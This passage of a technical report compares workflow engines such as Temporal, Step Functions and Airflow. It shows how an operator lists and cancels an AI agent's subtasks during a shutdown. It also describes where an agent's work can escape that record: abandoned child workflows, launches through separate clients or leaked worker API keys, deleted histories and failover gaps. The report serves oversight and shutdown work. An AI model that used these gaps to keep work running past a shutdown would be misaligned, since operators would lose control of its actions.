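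The task state store has limits as evidence, however. Airflow deletes its entries after 30 days by default, or as soon as the task succeeds if a developer sets it to. Users can edit entries through the web interface, so a value may not be what the task wrote. Astronomer, a company that sells a hosted version of Airflow, notes that the store is still marked as experimental.

### How Airflow ties a triggered run to its task

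The nearest thing to a child workflow in Airflow is a DAG run that a task starts with TriggerDagRunOperator. (Airflow calls its task templates operators. Elsewhere in this section, an operator is the person trying to stop the agent.) The Apache Airflow source code for it shows the following steps for Airflow 2:

1. The task adds some data about itself to the new run's configuration, if an optional package called OpenLineage is running.
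2. It chooses a run ID, which Airflow generates unless the developer supplies one.
3. It asks Airflow to create the DAG run, and Airflow adds a row for it to the database.
4. It saves the new run's ID as an XCom called `trigger_run_id`.
5. It finishes, unless the developer has told it to wait for the new run.

In Airflow 3, the task passes the request to other code on the worker instead of performing steps 3 and 4. The web interface still finds the triggered run by reading the same XCom.

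The parent's pointer to its child is an XCom, and an operator can lose it in two ways. In Airflow 2, if the worker fails after step 3 but before step 4, no XCom refers to the new run. And if the task finishes step 4 and then retries, perhaps because it was waiting for the child and the child failed, Airflow doesn't keep the earlier XCom. The retry normally starts another run with a new ID, which replaces the first run's ID. If the first run is still going, perhaps because someone has cleared it, the parent task's XCom no longer identifies it.

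The child's row doesn't make up for this. Apache Airflow's *Source code for airflow.models.dagrun* describes its `triggered_by` column as the component that triggered the run, so the column might show that a task started the run, but not which task. The source code for TriggerDagRunOperator also gives the run the type "manual", the same type as a run that a person starts. Apache Airflow's *Release Notes* for version 3.3.0 mention a new run type for operators, which should make these runs easier to identify.

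### OpenLineage parent data

OpenLineage is an open standard for recording which jobs produced which data, and it includes fields for a job's parent. In step 1 above, TriggerDagRunOperator can copy six values into the new run's configuration. These are the run ID, job name and namespace of the triggering task, and the same three values for the job at the root of the tree. Someone who finds such a run can identify the root job without tracing each parent.

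Apache Airflow's *OpenLineage Job Hierarchy & Macros* explains that, since version 1.10.0 of Airflow's standard package, the triggering task by default passes parent data to the run it starts, but only where OpenLineage is installed and enabled. If this fails, Airflow logs a message and starts the run without the parent data. That is sensible for data tracking, since a missing label should not stop a pipeline, but during a shutdown, a run without parent data could still be the agent's.

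The values are in the `conf` column of the child's row, so an operator can search Airflow's own database for them. But OpenLineage gives each run a different identifier from Airflow's, so the operator has to match the two through OpenLineage's events. The triggering task's events can also help, but only its completion event includes the triggered run's ID, and a task that is still waiting for its child has not produced that event yet.

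The parent data can also be wrong. According to Apache Airflow's *Source code for airflow.providers.standard.utils.openlineage*, Airflow does not overwrite parent identifiers that are already in the configuration. If R triggers A, and A passes its own configuration to A1, A1 will have R's task as its parent. Forwarding an input can cause the same mistake in Step Functions.

The `reset_dag_run` setting causes another problem. With this setting, a task that tries to start an existing run clears that run and makes it run again. Airflow doesn't change the run's configuration, so the run would keep the parent data from the task that first created it, even though a different task restarted it.

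If an agent's tool starts a DAG run through Airflow's web API, as W's launch would in the running example, the developer has to supply the parent data. Airflow can also start a DAG run when data it depends on, called an *asset*, changes. OpenLineage gives such a run no parent but lists the tasks that updated the asset. If an agent's task and an unrelated pipeline both contributed to the same run, the operator has to decide whether the run counts as the agent's work.

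### Timers and retention in Airflow

Airflow records some future work as database rows. Each DAG run has a `run_after` column with the earliest time it may start, and since version 3.3.0 a task that triggers a run can set this time. If an agent scheduled a check for next week this way, an operator would already find a row for it.

For a DAG with a regular schedule, the scheduler creates each run only when it is due. If an agent has created or enabled a daily DAG, tomorrow's run has no row today, so the operator has to check the schedules as well as the runs.

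Airflow never deletes this data automatically, according to Astronomer, so its record can outlast those in the hosted services. However, large tables slow Airflow down, especially above 50 GiB, which gives administrators a reason to delete old rows. An operator should check when rows were last deleted before concluding that a missing run never existed.

### Amazon SWF, Azure Durable Functions and DBOS

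Amazon SWF is older than Step Functions and much more like Temporal. It has child workflows and timers, and the first event of a child's history identifies the parent. AWS limits a history to 25,000 events and a workflow's run time to one year. The customer chooses how long SWF keeps closed workflows, up to 90 days.

SWF also has *child policies* with the same three choices as Temporal's parent close policy, but it applies them only when someone terminates the parent or the parent times out, not when the parent completes. An operator who knows Temporal might therefore expect SWF to stop a child when its parent finishes, and find it still running. SWF applies a single policy to all of a workflow's children, whereas a Temporal developer sets one for each child.

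Azure Durable Functions replays workflow code against an event history, much as Temporal does. It calls a workflow an *orchestration* and a child a *sub-orchestration*. The parent's history has an event for each sub-orchestration and timer it creates, and a sub-orchestration's start event refers to its parent. Durable Functions can use several storage systems, only some of which update the history and the work queue in a single transaction. With the others, a task might start running shortly before its event is in the history.

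Durable Functions normally keeps history until someone purges it. Like Temporal, it has a continue-as-new feature, but its version discards the old history, so an operator cannot search a long-lived agent's earlier runs as they could in Temporal. They would have to start from the children and follow their references back to the parent.

DBOS is a library that runs inside the developer's program and keeps its records in a database, usually PostgreSQL. It stores a row for a workflow before running it, but it stores an ordinary step's result only once the step has finished. DBOS can still recover by running an unfinished step again. As with Temporal's local activities, though, a tool call may have no entry while it is running. An operator can see that the workflow is active but has to work out from the code which step comes next.

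DBOS records a child workflow's ID among the parent's steps. Unless the developer chooses a different ID, the child's ID also begins with the parent's, so an operator can often recognise a family of workflows from the IDs alone. These records stay in the database until a person or a clean-up policy deletes them.

### The engines compared

The table covers only work that the developer starts through the engine's own features. In every engine listed, a launch through a separate client, like W's, is not automatically linked to its parent.

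| Engine | Is the launch stored before the work runs? | Does the child point to its parent? | Can the parent list its children? | Are timers recorded? | How long does the record last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Yes, except local activities and side effects | Yes | Yes, run by run | Yes | For a set period after closing |
| Step Functions, Standard | Apparently, from the order of events | Through a Map Run, or if the developer adds the ID | Yes, from its task events and Map Runs | Yes, as wait states | 90 days after closing, or 30 on request |
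| Step Functions, Express | No stored history; logs only | If the developer adds the ID | Only from logs | Only in logs | As long as the logs |
| Amazon SWF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 90 days after closing |
| Airflow | Yes, as a row | Only with OpenLineage or similar data | Only through XComs, which a retry can remove | Partly; future scheduled runs have no row | Until someone deletes the rows |
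| Azure Durable Functions | Depends on the storage system | Yes | Yes, until it continues as new | Yes | Normally until someone purges it |
| DBOS | Workflows yes, ordinary steps no | By default, through its ID | Yes | Yes, as a wake-up time | Until someone or a policy deletes the rows |

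## Arranging an agent so that its subtasks appear in the record

A workflow engine can list only the steps that a developer has defined separately. Temporal tracks every change of state in a child workflow, but for an activity it keeps only the input, the output and the retries. The same agent can therefore produce a history of eleven events or several hundred, depending on how its developer divided its work.

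According to *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, most agents share one basic loop, whether they write code or work as personal assistants. Their developers therefore choose from much the same three designs. They can run the whole loop inside one activity, or make each model call and tool call its own activity. They can also make each *subagent* (an agent given part of another agent's job) a child workflow. In the running example, A, B, C, A1 and A2 are subagents, each with its own workflow.

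### The whole loop in one activity

Running the whole agent in one activity takes the least work, since a developer can call an existing agent program without changing it. R's workflow code then has a single step, and the subagents are function calls inside that activity. While the agent runs, R's history shows one ActivityTaskScheduled event. Only R and this activity, out of the 11 items in the task tree, would still be on record. The overnight wait would be a pause in the worker's memory instead of a timer on the server.

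Abnormal AI, an email security company, used to run its agents in a similar way without a workflow engine. Each agent run was a single message in Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs. Kafka tracked the message but not the agent's progress, so an agent that failed near the end started again from the beginning. As the agents made more calls, each restart repeated more work, so Abnormal AI moved to Temporal and made each call a separate activity. It did this for reliability, but the old design would also have left an operator with no list of what a half-finished run had started.

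A restart can also add to the work to undo. Temporal (2025) describes a hypothetical travel agent that books flights to Whistler in Canada, then crashes while looking for a hotel. After the restart, the model chooses Japan, and the agent books flights there too. Temporal's automatic retry can cause this if the whole loop is one activity. The history would show a second attempt but not the Whistler booking.

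### An activity for each call

Here the loop is workflow code, and each model call or tool call is an activity. If a call fails, the engine retries only that call. The subagents still run inside R's code, so the record of the running example would contain six items: R, its timer and the four pending activities. An operator could see that a web search is pending and read its input.

However, all four activities would belong to R, and the engine would have no entry for A or B as a unit. The operator could tell which subagent asked for a search only from what the developer put in the activity's input. C also could not outlive R, because Temporal always cancels an activity when it cancels the activity's workflow.

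### A child workflow for each subagent

With child workflows, all 11 items appear, and the operator can inspect or stop B without affecting A. Temporal provides a sample of this design, in which a model writes a plan and the parent runs each step as a child workflow with its own agent loop. The plan may have two steps in one run and ten in another, and each step gets its own history.

Temporal generally recommends using a single workflow that calls activities until there is a clear reason for child workflows, since children produce more events and several workflows are harder to reason about than one. Having to list and stop subagents individually seems like a clear reason, but a short-lived subagent that only summarises a document probably doesn't need its own workflow.

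None of the three designs would put W, P or J in the task tree.

### What each design costs

If R and its five subagents each take ten turns, with one model call and one tool call per turn, they make 120 calls. As in the earlier sample history, each activity takes six events, including those for the workflow task that follows it. Starting and finishing a workflow takes another five. Each child adds up to nine events to its parent's history: three for its request, start and completion, and three for each of the workflow tasks that follow its start and completion.

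| | Whole loop in one activity | An activity for each call | A child workflow for each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items on record in the running example | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Events in total | 5 + 6 = 11 | 5 + (120 × 6) = 725 | (6 × 125) + (5 × 9) = 795 |
| Events in the longest history | 11 | 725 | 152 (R) |
| Work repeated after a crash | possibly the whole run | unfinished calls | unfinished calls |

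The count leaves out the timer and assumes that every result arrives separately. Results that arrive together can share a workflow task, so the real numbers may be lower. A reply in the Temporal forum thread *Reasoning about amount of child workflows* estimates that 2,000 children produce around 10,000 events, or about five each.

Most of the added events come from recording each call. If a developer already does that, giving every subagent its own workflow adds only about 10% more events in this example and makes the longest history much shorter.

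The size limit may matter more than the event limit, because Temporal's sample agent passes the whole conversation to every model call. If every turn adds 5 KB to the conversation, the first call stores 5 KB, the second 10 KB, and so on. After *n* turns the inputs total about 2.5*n*² KB, which reaches the 50 MB limit at about 140 turns, when the history has only about 1,700 events. Six agents sharing R's history would reach the limit after about 57 turns each. With child workflows, each agent has its own 50 MB limit.

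Each activity also adds some delay, because the request and the result both pass through the server. Temporal notes that starting a child workflow takes longer than starting an activity. But a model usually takes seconds or minutes to respond, according to Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, so few users would notice the delay. It matters more for an agent that makes many fast tool calls. Its developer might use local activities instead, but would then lose the guarantee that the server stores each request before the work begins.

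### Why replay works when the model's answers vary

The engine stores each model answer as an activity's result, so it can replay an agent whose next step depends on a model. In Temporal's sample, each pass through the agent's loop runs an activity that gets the next action from the model, then runs the activity named in the model's answer.

Suppose the model answered "search for competitors' prices" and the worker crashed during the search. During replay, the code gets the stored answer and requests the same search, which matches the recorded event. The model makes new choices only after the code gets past the end of the record. DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* likewise explains that the results of earlier steps determine each new step, so storing those results preserves the agent's choices.

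The model's answer can be lost until the server has stored it. If the worker fails before then, the retry calls the model again and may get a different answer. This is usually harmless, because the agent has not acted on the lost answer. But if the model provider runs tools during the call, those tools may already have had effects.

### The OpenAI Agents SDK on Temporal

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for writing agents. It lets one agent call another as a tool or make a *handoff*, which passes the conversation to another agent. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* describes a package that runs these agents as workflows. By default, the package runs each model call as an activity, but how a tool appears in the history depends on how the developer defined it.

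| Part of the agent | Where it runs | Entry in the workflow's history |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | activity | its own activity |
| Handoff, or an agent called as a tool | the same workflow | none for the agent; its model calls appear as activities |
| Tool defined with `activity_as_tool` | activity | its own activity |
| Tool defined with `function_tool` | workflow code | none |
| Tool hosted by OpenAI, such as web search | OpenAI's servers | only the model call |
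| Operation on a registered tool server | activity | its own activity |
| Command in a sandbox | activity | its own activity |

Neither a handoff nor a nested agent becomes a child workflow, so an operator who looks for children of R would find none, even if R had passed work to five other agents. The stored model answers would include the requests to those agents, but the operator would have to read the text to find them. A developer who wants separate workflows has to start them in code. deepagent-temporal's *Sub-Agents as Child Workflows* describes a third-party add-on for a different framework, Deep Agents. The add-on intercepts each call to a subagent and starts a child workflow instead.

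The `function_tool` row is the easiest to get wrong, because `function_tool` is the SDK's standard way to define a tool. Temporal tells developers not to use it for network, database or file operations. A tool that uses it for these anyway can act on the outside world without having its own event in the history.

Sandbox support, which is still in pre-release, gives an agent a shell and a file system, and each command becomes an activity. The history would therefore contain the command that launched process P, but not whether P is still running. One of the sandboxes runs commands directly on the worker's machine and gives them a copy of the worker's environment, including any API keys. An agent could use those keys to start work that doesn't appear in any history. Temporal recommends this sandbox only for local development with trusted prompts.

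*Introducing Temporal and agentic sandboxes* (Ruhe and Steving, 2026) describes a demonstration that does use child workflows. A manager workflow keeps a list of agent sessions, and a user can *fork* a session to create a second agent with the same conversation and files. The manager starts the new agent as its own child, with the policy "abandon", so the engine records the manager as the parent, not the original agent. Someone who stopped the original agent and all its descendants would miss the copy. They could still find the connection in the manager's history, where the activities that paused and read the original have its workflow ID as input.

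### Cloudflare Workflows and Agents

The sample agent in Cloudflare's *Build a Durable AI Agent* runs on Workflows, Cloudflare's workflow engine. The agent wraps each model call and each tool call in a step, and the engine stores the step's result. Each tool step's name contains the turn number and the identifier that the model gave to its request, so a reader can match every tool call to the model response that requested it. Temporal's event numbers do not make this possible, but a Temporal developer could get a similar link by including the identifier in the activity's input.

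The Agents product stores its records differently. An agent is a *Durable Object*, a program with its own small database that Cloudflare puts to sleep when idle and wakes when a message or alarm arrives. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* explains that a subagent is another Durable Object with separate storage, whose functions the parent calls directly. It is not a child workflow. When an agent uses a subagent as a tool, the parent keeps a small register of these runs, according to Cloudflare. When the parent calls a subagent more directly, the developer's code has to handle cancellation.

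An agent can also start workflows, and Cloudflare's *Workflows Integration* lists functions it can use to find its workflows by status and terminate them. According to Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point* (2026), subagents have also been able to start workflows since June 2026, and messages from a workflow go back to the subagent that started it. The same release fixed a bug that could leave a healthy subagent run abandoned as "interrupted" after a software update.

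If someone built the market study this way, the operator would have to combine R's register of subagents, the workflows each agent had started, and the scheduled tasks in each agent's database. Scheduled tasks need particular care because they can wake an agent that appears inactive. Stopping a subagent with the abort function also stops its own subagents, but Cloudflare notes that the function keeps their storage and that the aborted subagent starts again the next time its parent calls it.

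### Choices to make at launch

The workflow ID is the simplest example of information that is easy to add when a task starts and hard to reconstruct later. Temporal recommends building it from something meaningful, although its code samples use random IDs. With an ID such as `study-17/A/A1`, an operator can see where the subagent belongs before opening its history. Such an ID also makes duplicates less likely, since a second attempt to start the same subtask would use the same ID. The launching code should construct the ID instead of accepting a name from the model, because the operator will rely on it.

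Each workflow should also have a stored label that names the root agent. Mistral AI's workflow product adds this automatically, and every event holds the root's execution ID as well as the parent's. In Temporal, a developer can add the root's ID as a *search attribute*, a field that operators can search by, and pass it on to every child. If B's activity also put this label on W, the label would connect W to R. It would be better for workflow code to start W as a child, so that the link would not depend on the tool.

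Every task needs a timeout, which limits how long a forgotten subtask can last. The OpenAI integration gives a model call 60 seconds by default, but this *start-to-close* timeout covers only one attempt, and Temporal schedules a retry when that time runs out. A *schedule-to-close* timeout covers all the attempts. Child workflows can also have an overall time limit, which is most useful for those that may outlive their parents. The developer has to allow for legitimate waiting, since a one-day limit would end the stock agent long before its goods arrived. A limit on turns is another safeguard, and Cloudflare's sample agent stops after ten.

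Tools that run for more than a short time should send heartbeats, which are also how they learn of a cancellation. The tool's code has to send the heartbeats, so setting a heartbeat timeout is not enough. Local activities do not support heartbeats, which is another reason not to run long tools that way.

Finally, no child should have the policy "abandon" without a recorded reason. Developers can set it without noticing. In Mistral AI's product, for example, starting a child without waiting for its result sets "abandon" by default. The launching code could require a reason, a responsible person and an expected end date, and put them in the child's input. The first event of the child's history would then include these details, even after the engine had deleted the parent's history.

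## Listing an agent's outstanding subtasks

An operator can list a Temporal agent's subtasks by first walking the task tree, starting at the root workflow and following the recorded links to every descendant. The walk reads the server's stored state directly, so it is up to date, but it only reaches linked workflows. The operator can then search an index of all workflows to catch anything the walk missed, including unlinked workflows, though the search results may be out of date.

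### The procedure in Temporal

The operator can start with any of the agent's workflows, such as A1. Temporal's *Interface*, a reference page for a workflow's first event, lists a `rootWorkflowExecution` field that identifies the root workflow, so the operator doesn't have to trace each parent in turn. The field is empty for a workflow without a parent, because Temporal treats that workflow as its own root. W has no parent, so an operator who started there would not reach R.

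The operator then makes two requests for each workflow. The first, DescribeWorkflowExecution, returns the workflow's current state. Temporal's reference page for the response, *Class*, lists fields for pending activities, child workflows, Nexus operations (calls to work in another namespace) and workflow tasks, but not for timers. The second request therefore fetches the workflow's event history, where a pending timer has a TimerStarted event but no later TimerFired or TimerCanceled event.

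The history is also the safer source for finding a workflow's children. On Temporal's forum, temporal_salmon asked how to list them and settled on the pending-children field (*Retrieving a parent workflows children/child executions*). This works for direct children that are still open. Suppose R started A, and A has finished but left an abandoned child running. A program that follows only pending children will miss that child because A is no longer pending. R's history still contains the request for A, so a program that reads the history can find A and then its child.

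The whole procedure is:

```
to_visit = [root];  visited = [];  found = []

repeat:
    while to_visit is not empty:
        w = take the next workflow from to_visit
        if w is in visited: skip it
        add w to visited

        state = describe(w)
        if w is open:
            add w, its pending activities and its
                pending Nexus operations to found

        for each run of w that the server still stores:
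            events = read_history(run)
            add each child it requested to to_visit,
                unless the start failed
            if the run is open:   add its pending timers to found
            if the run is closed: add its unfinished activities to found

    for each open workflow in search(root ID or label):
        if it is not in visited: add it to to_visit
until to_visit is empty
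```

The loop reads every stored run because an agent that has continued as new may have abandoned children in earlier runs. It includes unfinished activities from closed runs because a worker may still be running their code.

The describe request should contain only the child's workflow ID, so that the server returns the latest run. But if the child has closed, an unrelated workflow may have reused its ID. To check whether the returned run belongs to the child, the operator can compare the `firstExecutionRunId` in that run's first event with the child's run ID in the parent's history.

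If a describe request returns "not found", the program should report this instead of moving on. The server may have deleted the workflow's record, or it may not have started the child yet.

An open workflow belongs on the list even if nothing inside it is pending, because it may be waiting for a signal or a retry. Cadence, the engine that Temporal's founders developed into Temporal, uses internal timers for retries and delayed starts, and these do not appear in the history as timer events. Temporal probably works the same way. An activity between two attempts still appears as pending, but a workflow waiting for its next attempt may show nothing pending.

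### Results for the running example

The procedure visits R first, then R's three children, then A's two.

| Step | Request | New items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | describe R and read its history | R, 1 timer | 2 |
| 2 | the same for A | A | 3 |
| 3 | the same for B | B, 1 activity | 5 |
| 4 | the same for C | C, 1 activity | 7 |
| 5 | the same for A1 | A1, 1 activity | 9 |
| 6 | the same for A2 | A2, 1 activity | 11 |
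| 7 | search for open workflows with root R | none | 11 |
| 8 | search for all open workflows | W | 12 |

The six describe calls find ten of the 11 recorded items in the task tree, and R's history adds the last one, the timer. Step 7 returns the same six workflows. Step 8, which goes beyond the pseudocode, adds W and brings the total to 12 of 14. The background process P and the batch job J are missing because the engine did not start them.

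Step 8 is easy here because the example has only seven open workflows. A shared namespace may have thousands, and the operator would have to work out which of them belong to the agent. The following query narrows the results to open workflows that started after R and have no parent:

```
ExecutionStatus = 'Running'
  AND StartTime >= '<time R started>'
  AND ParentWorkflowId IS NULL
```

W would still appear alongside every other independent job from the same period. If B's activity had put R's label on W, a search for that label in step 7 would have found W immediately.

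A search for open workflows also misses schedules, which Temporal uses to start workflows at set times. If one of the agent's tools scheduled a workflow for next week, that workflow doesn't exist yet, so the operator has to list schedules separately with a `ListSchedules` request. Once a schedule has started a workflow, the `TemporalScheduledById` field in the index gives the schedule's ID. The operator also has to list standalone activities separately, since they run without a workflow.

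### Which fields an operator can search

As of July 2026, Temporal's main documentation does not make it clear that an operator can search by parent or root. Temporal's *Search Attributes* has a table of the fields that every server provides, and neither is in it. Temporal's *List Filter*, which explains the query language, doesn't mention them either. They appear in the server's release notes. According to Temporal's *Releases*, version 1.23.0 added `ParentWorkflowId` and `ParentRunId`, and Temporal's *v1.24.0* (2024) announces `RootWorkflowId` and `RootRunId`. If R's workflow ID is `study-17`, the query for step 7 is:

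```
(WorkflowId = 'study-17' OR RootWorkflowId = 'study-17')
  AND ExecutionStatus = 'Running'
```

The first condition is there because the root field is empty in R's first event and might also be empty in the index.

The query uses the root's workflow ID because the root's run ID can change. When a root workflow continues as new, Temporal treats the new run as its own root, so children started before and after the change have different root run IDs. A search by `RootRunId` would find only one group, while a search by `RootWorkflowId` finds both. The same applies if someone resets the root. If an unrelated job has reused the workflow ID, its children will also appear, and the operator can separate them by `RootRunId`.

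Testing the query on a tree whose members the operator already knows can reveal two problems. Workflows that started before an upgrade to version 1.24 may have no root in the index. Some developers may also have created their own `ParentWorkflowId` field, as the reply to temporal_salmon suggested. Temporal warns that attempts to set a custom field with this name fail from version 1.23.0 on, but it offers a temporary setting that makes the server ignore the values instead.

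A search for a custom label is reliable only if the field matches the whole value, as type Keyword does. A field of type Text splits the value into words, and Temporal returns any workflow that shares at least one word with the query. A Text search for `study-17` looks for "study" or "17", so it also returns `study-18`. Keyword fields also support prefix searches, so if the developer has built the workflow IDs as paths, `WorkflowId STARTS_WITH 'study-17/'` finds the subagents without any label.

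According to Temporal, a workflow keeps its labels by default when it continues as new. On MySQL and PostgreSQL, a custom field belongs to one namespace, so an administrator has to create it in every namespace where the agent may start work.

### Delays in the search index

Temporal's search feature, *Visibility*, uses a separate store that the server updates in the background after changing a workflow's main record. Temporal says the delay is usually short but can be several seconds or more, and it guarantees no upper limit for its cloud service. A reply in the forum thread *Tempolar Workflow Conflict Status* puts the typical delay at two to three seconds, and longer when the system is busy. The user who started the thread had seen workflows listed as "Running" when their own pages showed "Completed".

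Closed workflows in the results do little harm, because the operator can describe each workflow and drop the closed ones. Missing workflows are a more serious problem. A workflow that started a second ago may not be in the index yet, and the results would not show that it is missing. The walk would still find it if it had a recorded parent, since describe requests do not use the index. W has no parent, so the operator depends on the index. They can wait and search again, but without an upper limit on the indexing delay, they can't be certain that they have waited long enough.

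A program can also miss workflows by mishandling the server's responses. The server returns long lists in pages, each with a token for requesting the next, so a program that reads only the first page will miss the rest. Temporal aims for 99.5% availability for these requests on its cloud service, so one request in 200 could fail while Temporal still meets its target. If the program treats a failed request as an empty list, the operator may conclude that nothing is running. A separate request returns the number of workflows that match a query. Temporal describes this count as approximate, so comparing it with the list can reveal a large gap but not a single missing workflow.

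Some developers avoid the index by having each parent keep its own list of children. A reply in *How to get all completed workflows from a parent-workflow in golang* suggests this, with the parent returning the list when a client queries it. For a shutdown, the parent's history is a better source because the operator can read it even when no worker is running to answer a query.

### A tree that grows during the walk

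If A starts a new child, A3, after the program has read A's history and moved on to B's, the program will probably leave A3 out of its results.

A second walk would find A3, and the operator might repeat the walk until it finds nothing new. This works for a small, slow agent. For a larger one, each walk takes longer and more workflows can start children in the meantime. If a tree has *n* workflows, reading each takes *s* seconds, and each starts a child every *m* seconds on average, then a walk takes *ns* seconds and the tree gains about *n*²*s*/*m* workflows in that time.

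If reading a workflow takes 0.2 seconds and each workflow starts a child every ten minutes, a tree of six workflows gains about 0.01 workflows per pass, so the second pass will almost certainly find nothing new. A tree of 55 gains about one per pass. A tree of 300 gains about 30, and the operator will probably never see a pass without new entries. Reading many workflows in parallel reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

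The list may be incomplete even after a pass that finds nothing new, because a parent can start another workflow after the program has read that parent's history. For example, an activity waiting for the model's answer may return a moment later, and the code may then start three more subagents. A single pass does find every linked workflow that existed when the pass began, as long as the histories are still available, because the server stores the request for a child in the parent's history before the child exists.

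The operator therefore has to block new launches before the last pass, for example by stopping the workers that run the agent's workflow code. The server keeps the records, but no code runs that could request another activity or child workflow. If a workflow has events its code hasn't processed, it will show a pending workflow task, which a worker will pick up when the workers restart.

Stopping these workers has some side effects and gaps:

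- Any other agents that share the workers will pause too.
- The server can still start a child that a workflow requested before the workers stopped, and it can still start workflows from schedules.
- Activities may run on other workers and continue. An activity that has its own client can start another workflow like W, so the operator also needs to withdraw its permission to start workflows.

Alternatively, the developer can have the launching code check a stop flag before it starts anything. This affects only one agent, but it works only if every launch goes through that code.

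### Deleted records

Temporal keeps a workflow's history while the workflow is open. After the workflow closes, the server keeps its history and index entry for the namespace's *retention period*, then deletes both. On Temporal's cloud service, this period is 30 days by default and at most 90, according to the company's *introducing workflow history export*. Other installations may keep records for much less time. Tracecat, a product built on Temporal, keeps closed workflows for 24 hours in two of its standard installations, according to its *temporal retention* documentation.

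A child with the policy "abandon" can therefore outlive its parent's record. In the forum thread *Workflow gets removed from temporal*, a developer describes a parent that started a 30-day child and then finished. When he later looked for the parent, he found no record of it. Someone replied that the default retention period was two days. The child was still there, and the developer could tell which workflow had started it because its workflow ID began with the parent's.

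If R had closed and passed its retention period, a walk from R would fail at the first request. A search by root would still work, because C's index entry contains R's workflow ID and remains for as long as C is open. The search also works when a workflow in the middle of the tree is gone, since every descendant's entry lists the same root. An operator who doesn't know the root's ID can list all open workflows that have a parent and then describe each parent. A "not found" response means the parent's record is gone while the child is still open.

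The search cannot recover the contents of a deleted history. If C closed after its activity had returned the identifier of batch job J, the server would eventually delete that identifier, even if J was still running. Organisations that run their own server can turn on Temporal's archival feature, which copies closed histories to other storage when the retention period ends. Customers of the cloud service can export theirs to Amazon's S3 storage. Either option must be set up before the history is deleted. A longer retention period also helps, but on the cloud service it cannot cover a child that runs for more than 90 days after its parent closes.

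### Work in other namespaces

Each search covers one namespace, so the operator has to repeat it for every namespace the agent could use. A pending Nexus operation in A2 shows that A2 is waiting for work in the pricing team's namespace. The pricing workflow is its own root, so searching there for workflows with R's ID as their root would not return it. The operator has to follow the operation's links or search for a label.

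The operator may also lack permission to read the other team's namespace, or the work may be in a different company's account. In either case, the list should include the Nexus operation and name whoever can check it. Leaving it out would make the list look complete even though nobody has checked that work.

### Missing events after a failover

Temporal's cloud service normally stores each change in three data centres (availability zones) before confirming it, so losing one of them loses no data, according to Temporal's *Outages and Recovery Objectives (RTO / RPO)*. Customers can also pay for a copy of a namespace in a second region. Temporal updates this copy after confirming each change, so it can be slightly behind. Temporal aims to keep this delay under a minute for 95% of updates.

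According to Temporal's *Failovers*, when the service switches to the copy (a *failover*), it first tries to pause traffic and send the remaining updates to the copy. If this takes more than ten seconds, the service activates the copy anyway, and any events that had not arrived are missing until the original region recovers.

Suppose R requests child A, A's activity begins, and the original region fails before the record of either event reaches the other region. The server normally records an ordinary activity before it runs, but the active server has no record of this one because the record exists only in the failed region. The worker may still be running the activity. R's code then continues from the copied history, requests A again, and gets a second A with the same workflow ID.

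When the original region returns, Temporal keeps one of the two workflows open and terminates the other. This doesn't undo what the terminated workflow's activities have already done. The new region may also rerun an activity that had already completed in the original region.

The copy can also be inconsistent, because Temporal sends each workflow's events in order but does not guarantee any order between workflows. If A's history has arrived but R's request for A has not, a walk from R would miss A, though the search by root might still find it.

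Temporal records every failover in the audit log as `FailoverNamespace` and also sends an email. But customers normally cannot see whether the service activated the copy before all the updates had arrived. An operator who finds such an entry should check how far behind the copy was at the time and treat any work from that interval as possibly missing or duplicated. They should run the whole procedure again once the original region is back. If that region never recovered, up to a minute of events could be lost permanently, although Temporal says this has never happened.

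### The same procedure in Step Functions and Airflow

The procedure is much the same in other engines, but the requests are different.

| Task | Temporal | Step Functions (Standard) | Airflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one run's state | DescribeWorkflowExecution | DescribeExecution | request the DAG run by its ID |
| Find pending steps | pending activities in the response | GetExecutionHistory: states entered but not left | list the run's unfinished task instances |
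| Find children | requests in the history | identifiers in the history; ListMapRuns for distributed maps | `trigger_run_id` XComs |
| Find timers | TimerStarted without a later event | WaitStateEntered without an exit | deferred tasks, future `run_after` times, DAG schedules |
| List all open runs | ListWorkflowExecutions | ListExecutions for each state machine, status RUNNING | list DAG runs in the states "queued" and "running" |

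In Step Functions, an operator listing subtasks has to check completed tasks as well as pending ones. For a distributed map, the operator passes the parent execution's identifier to ListMapRuns and then passes each Map Run's identifier to ListExecutions to get the child executions.

The final search takes more work than in Temporal. ListExecutions covers one state machine at a time, so the operator has to call ListStateMachines in every region and account the agent could use, then call ListExecutions for each state machine. ListExecutions cannot filter by input, so if a developer stored the parent's ID there, the operator has to call DescribeExecution for each open execution to find it. The list includes each execution's name, so a naming scheme that identifies the root avoids most of these calls.

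AWS describes both ListExecutions and DescribeExecution as eventually consistent, so even a lookup of a single execution may be slightly out of date. Neither works for ordinary Express executions. The operator may find it easier to block new Express executions and wait for the running ones to finish or reach their five-minute limit than to search the logs for them.

Airflow's web API reads the same database that the scheduler uses, so there is normally no separate index that could be out of date. The API accepts `~` in place of a DAG's ID to mean all DAGs, so the operator can list every queued or running DAG run with one query.

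An outstanding task inside a run can be "queued", "running", "scheduled", "restarting", "deferred" (waiting for an outside event without occupying a worker), "up_for_retry" or "up_for_reschedule". A task with no state yet may also start once the tasks before it finish. An operator who searches only for queued or running tasks could miss one that will start again in five minutes.

To follow a triggered run, the operator reads the `trigger_run_id` XCom and takes the target DAG's ID from the task's definition, because a run ID is unique only within its DAG. A retry can remove this XCom, so if the organisation uses OpenLineage, the operator should then search the `conf` column of all open runs for the root's OpenLineage data. The operator should check any remaining open runs by hand, starting with those that began after the agent did.

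## Cancelling the task tree

An operator who has listed an agent's workflows can stop each one by requesting cancellation, which lets its code clean up first, or by terminating it without cleanup. An activity that is already running may continue in either case.

### What each command does

When an operator requests cancellation of R, the server appends a WorkflowExecutionCancelRequested event to R's history and schedules a workflow task. A worker takes the task and runs R's code, which receives an error at the line where it was waiting, for example, on the timer. The code can then undo earlier steps before it returns. Temporal's *Cancellation* compares this to SIGTERM, the Unix signal for requesting that a process exit.

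When the operator terminates R, the server appends WorkflowExecutionTerminated and closes the workflow without scheduling a workflow task. Temporal compares this to killing a process and recommends it only for stuck workflows. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* lists a bug, a bad deployment and a missing worker as possible causes. Termination works in all three cases because it needs only the server.

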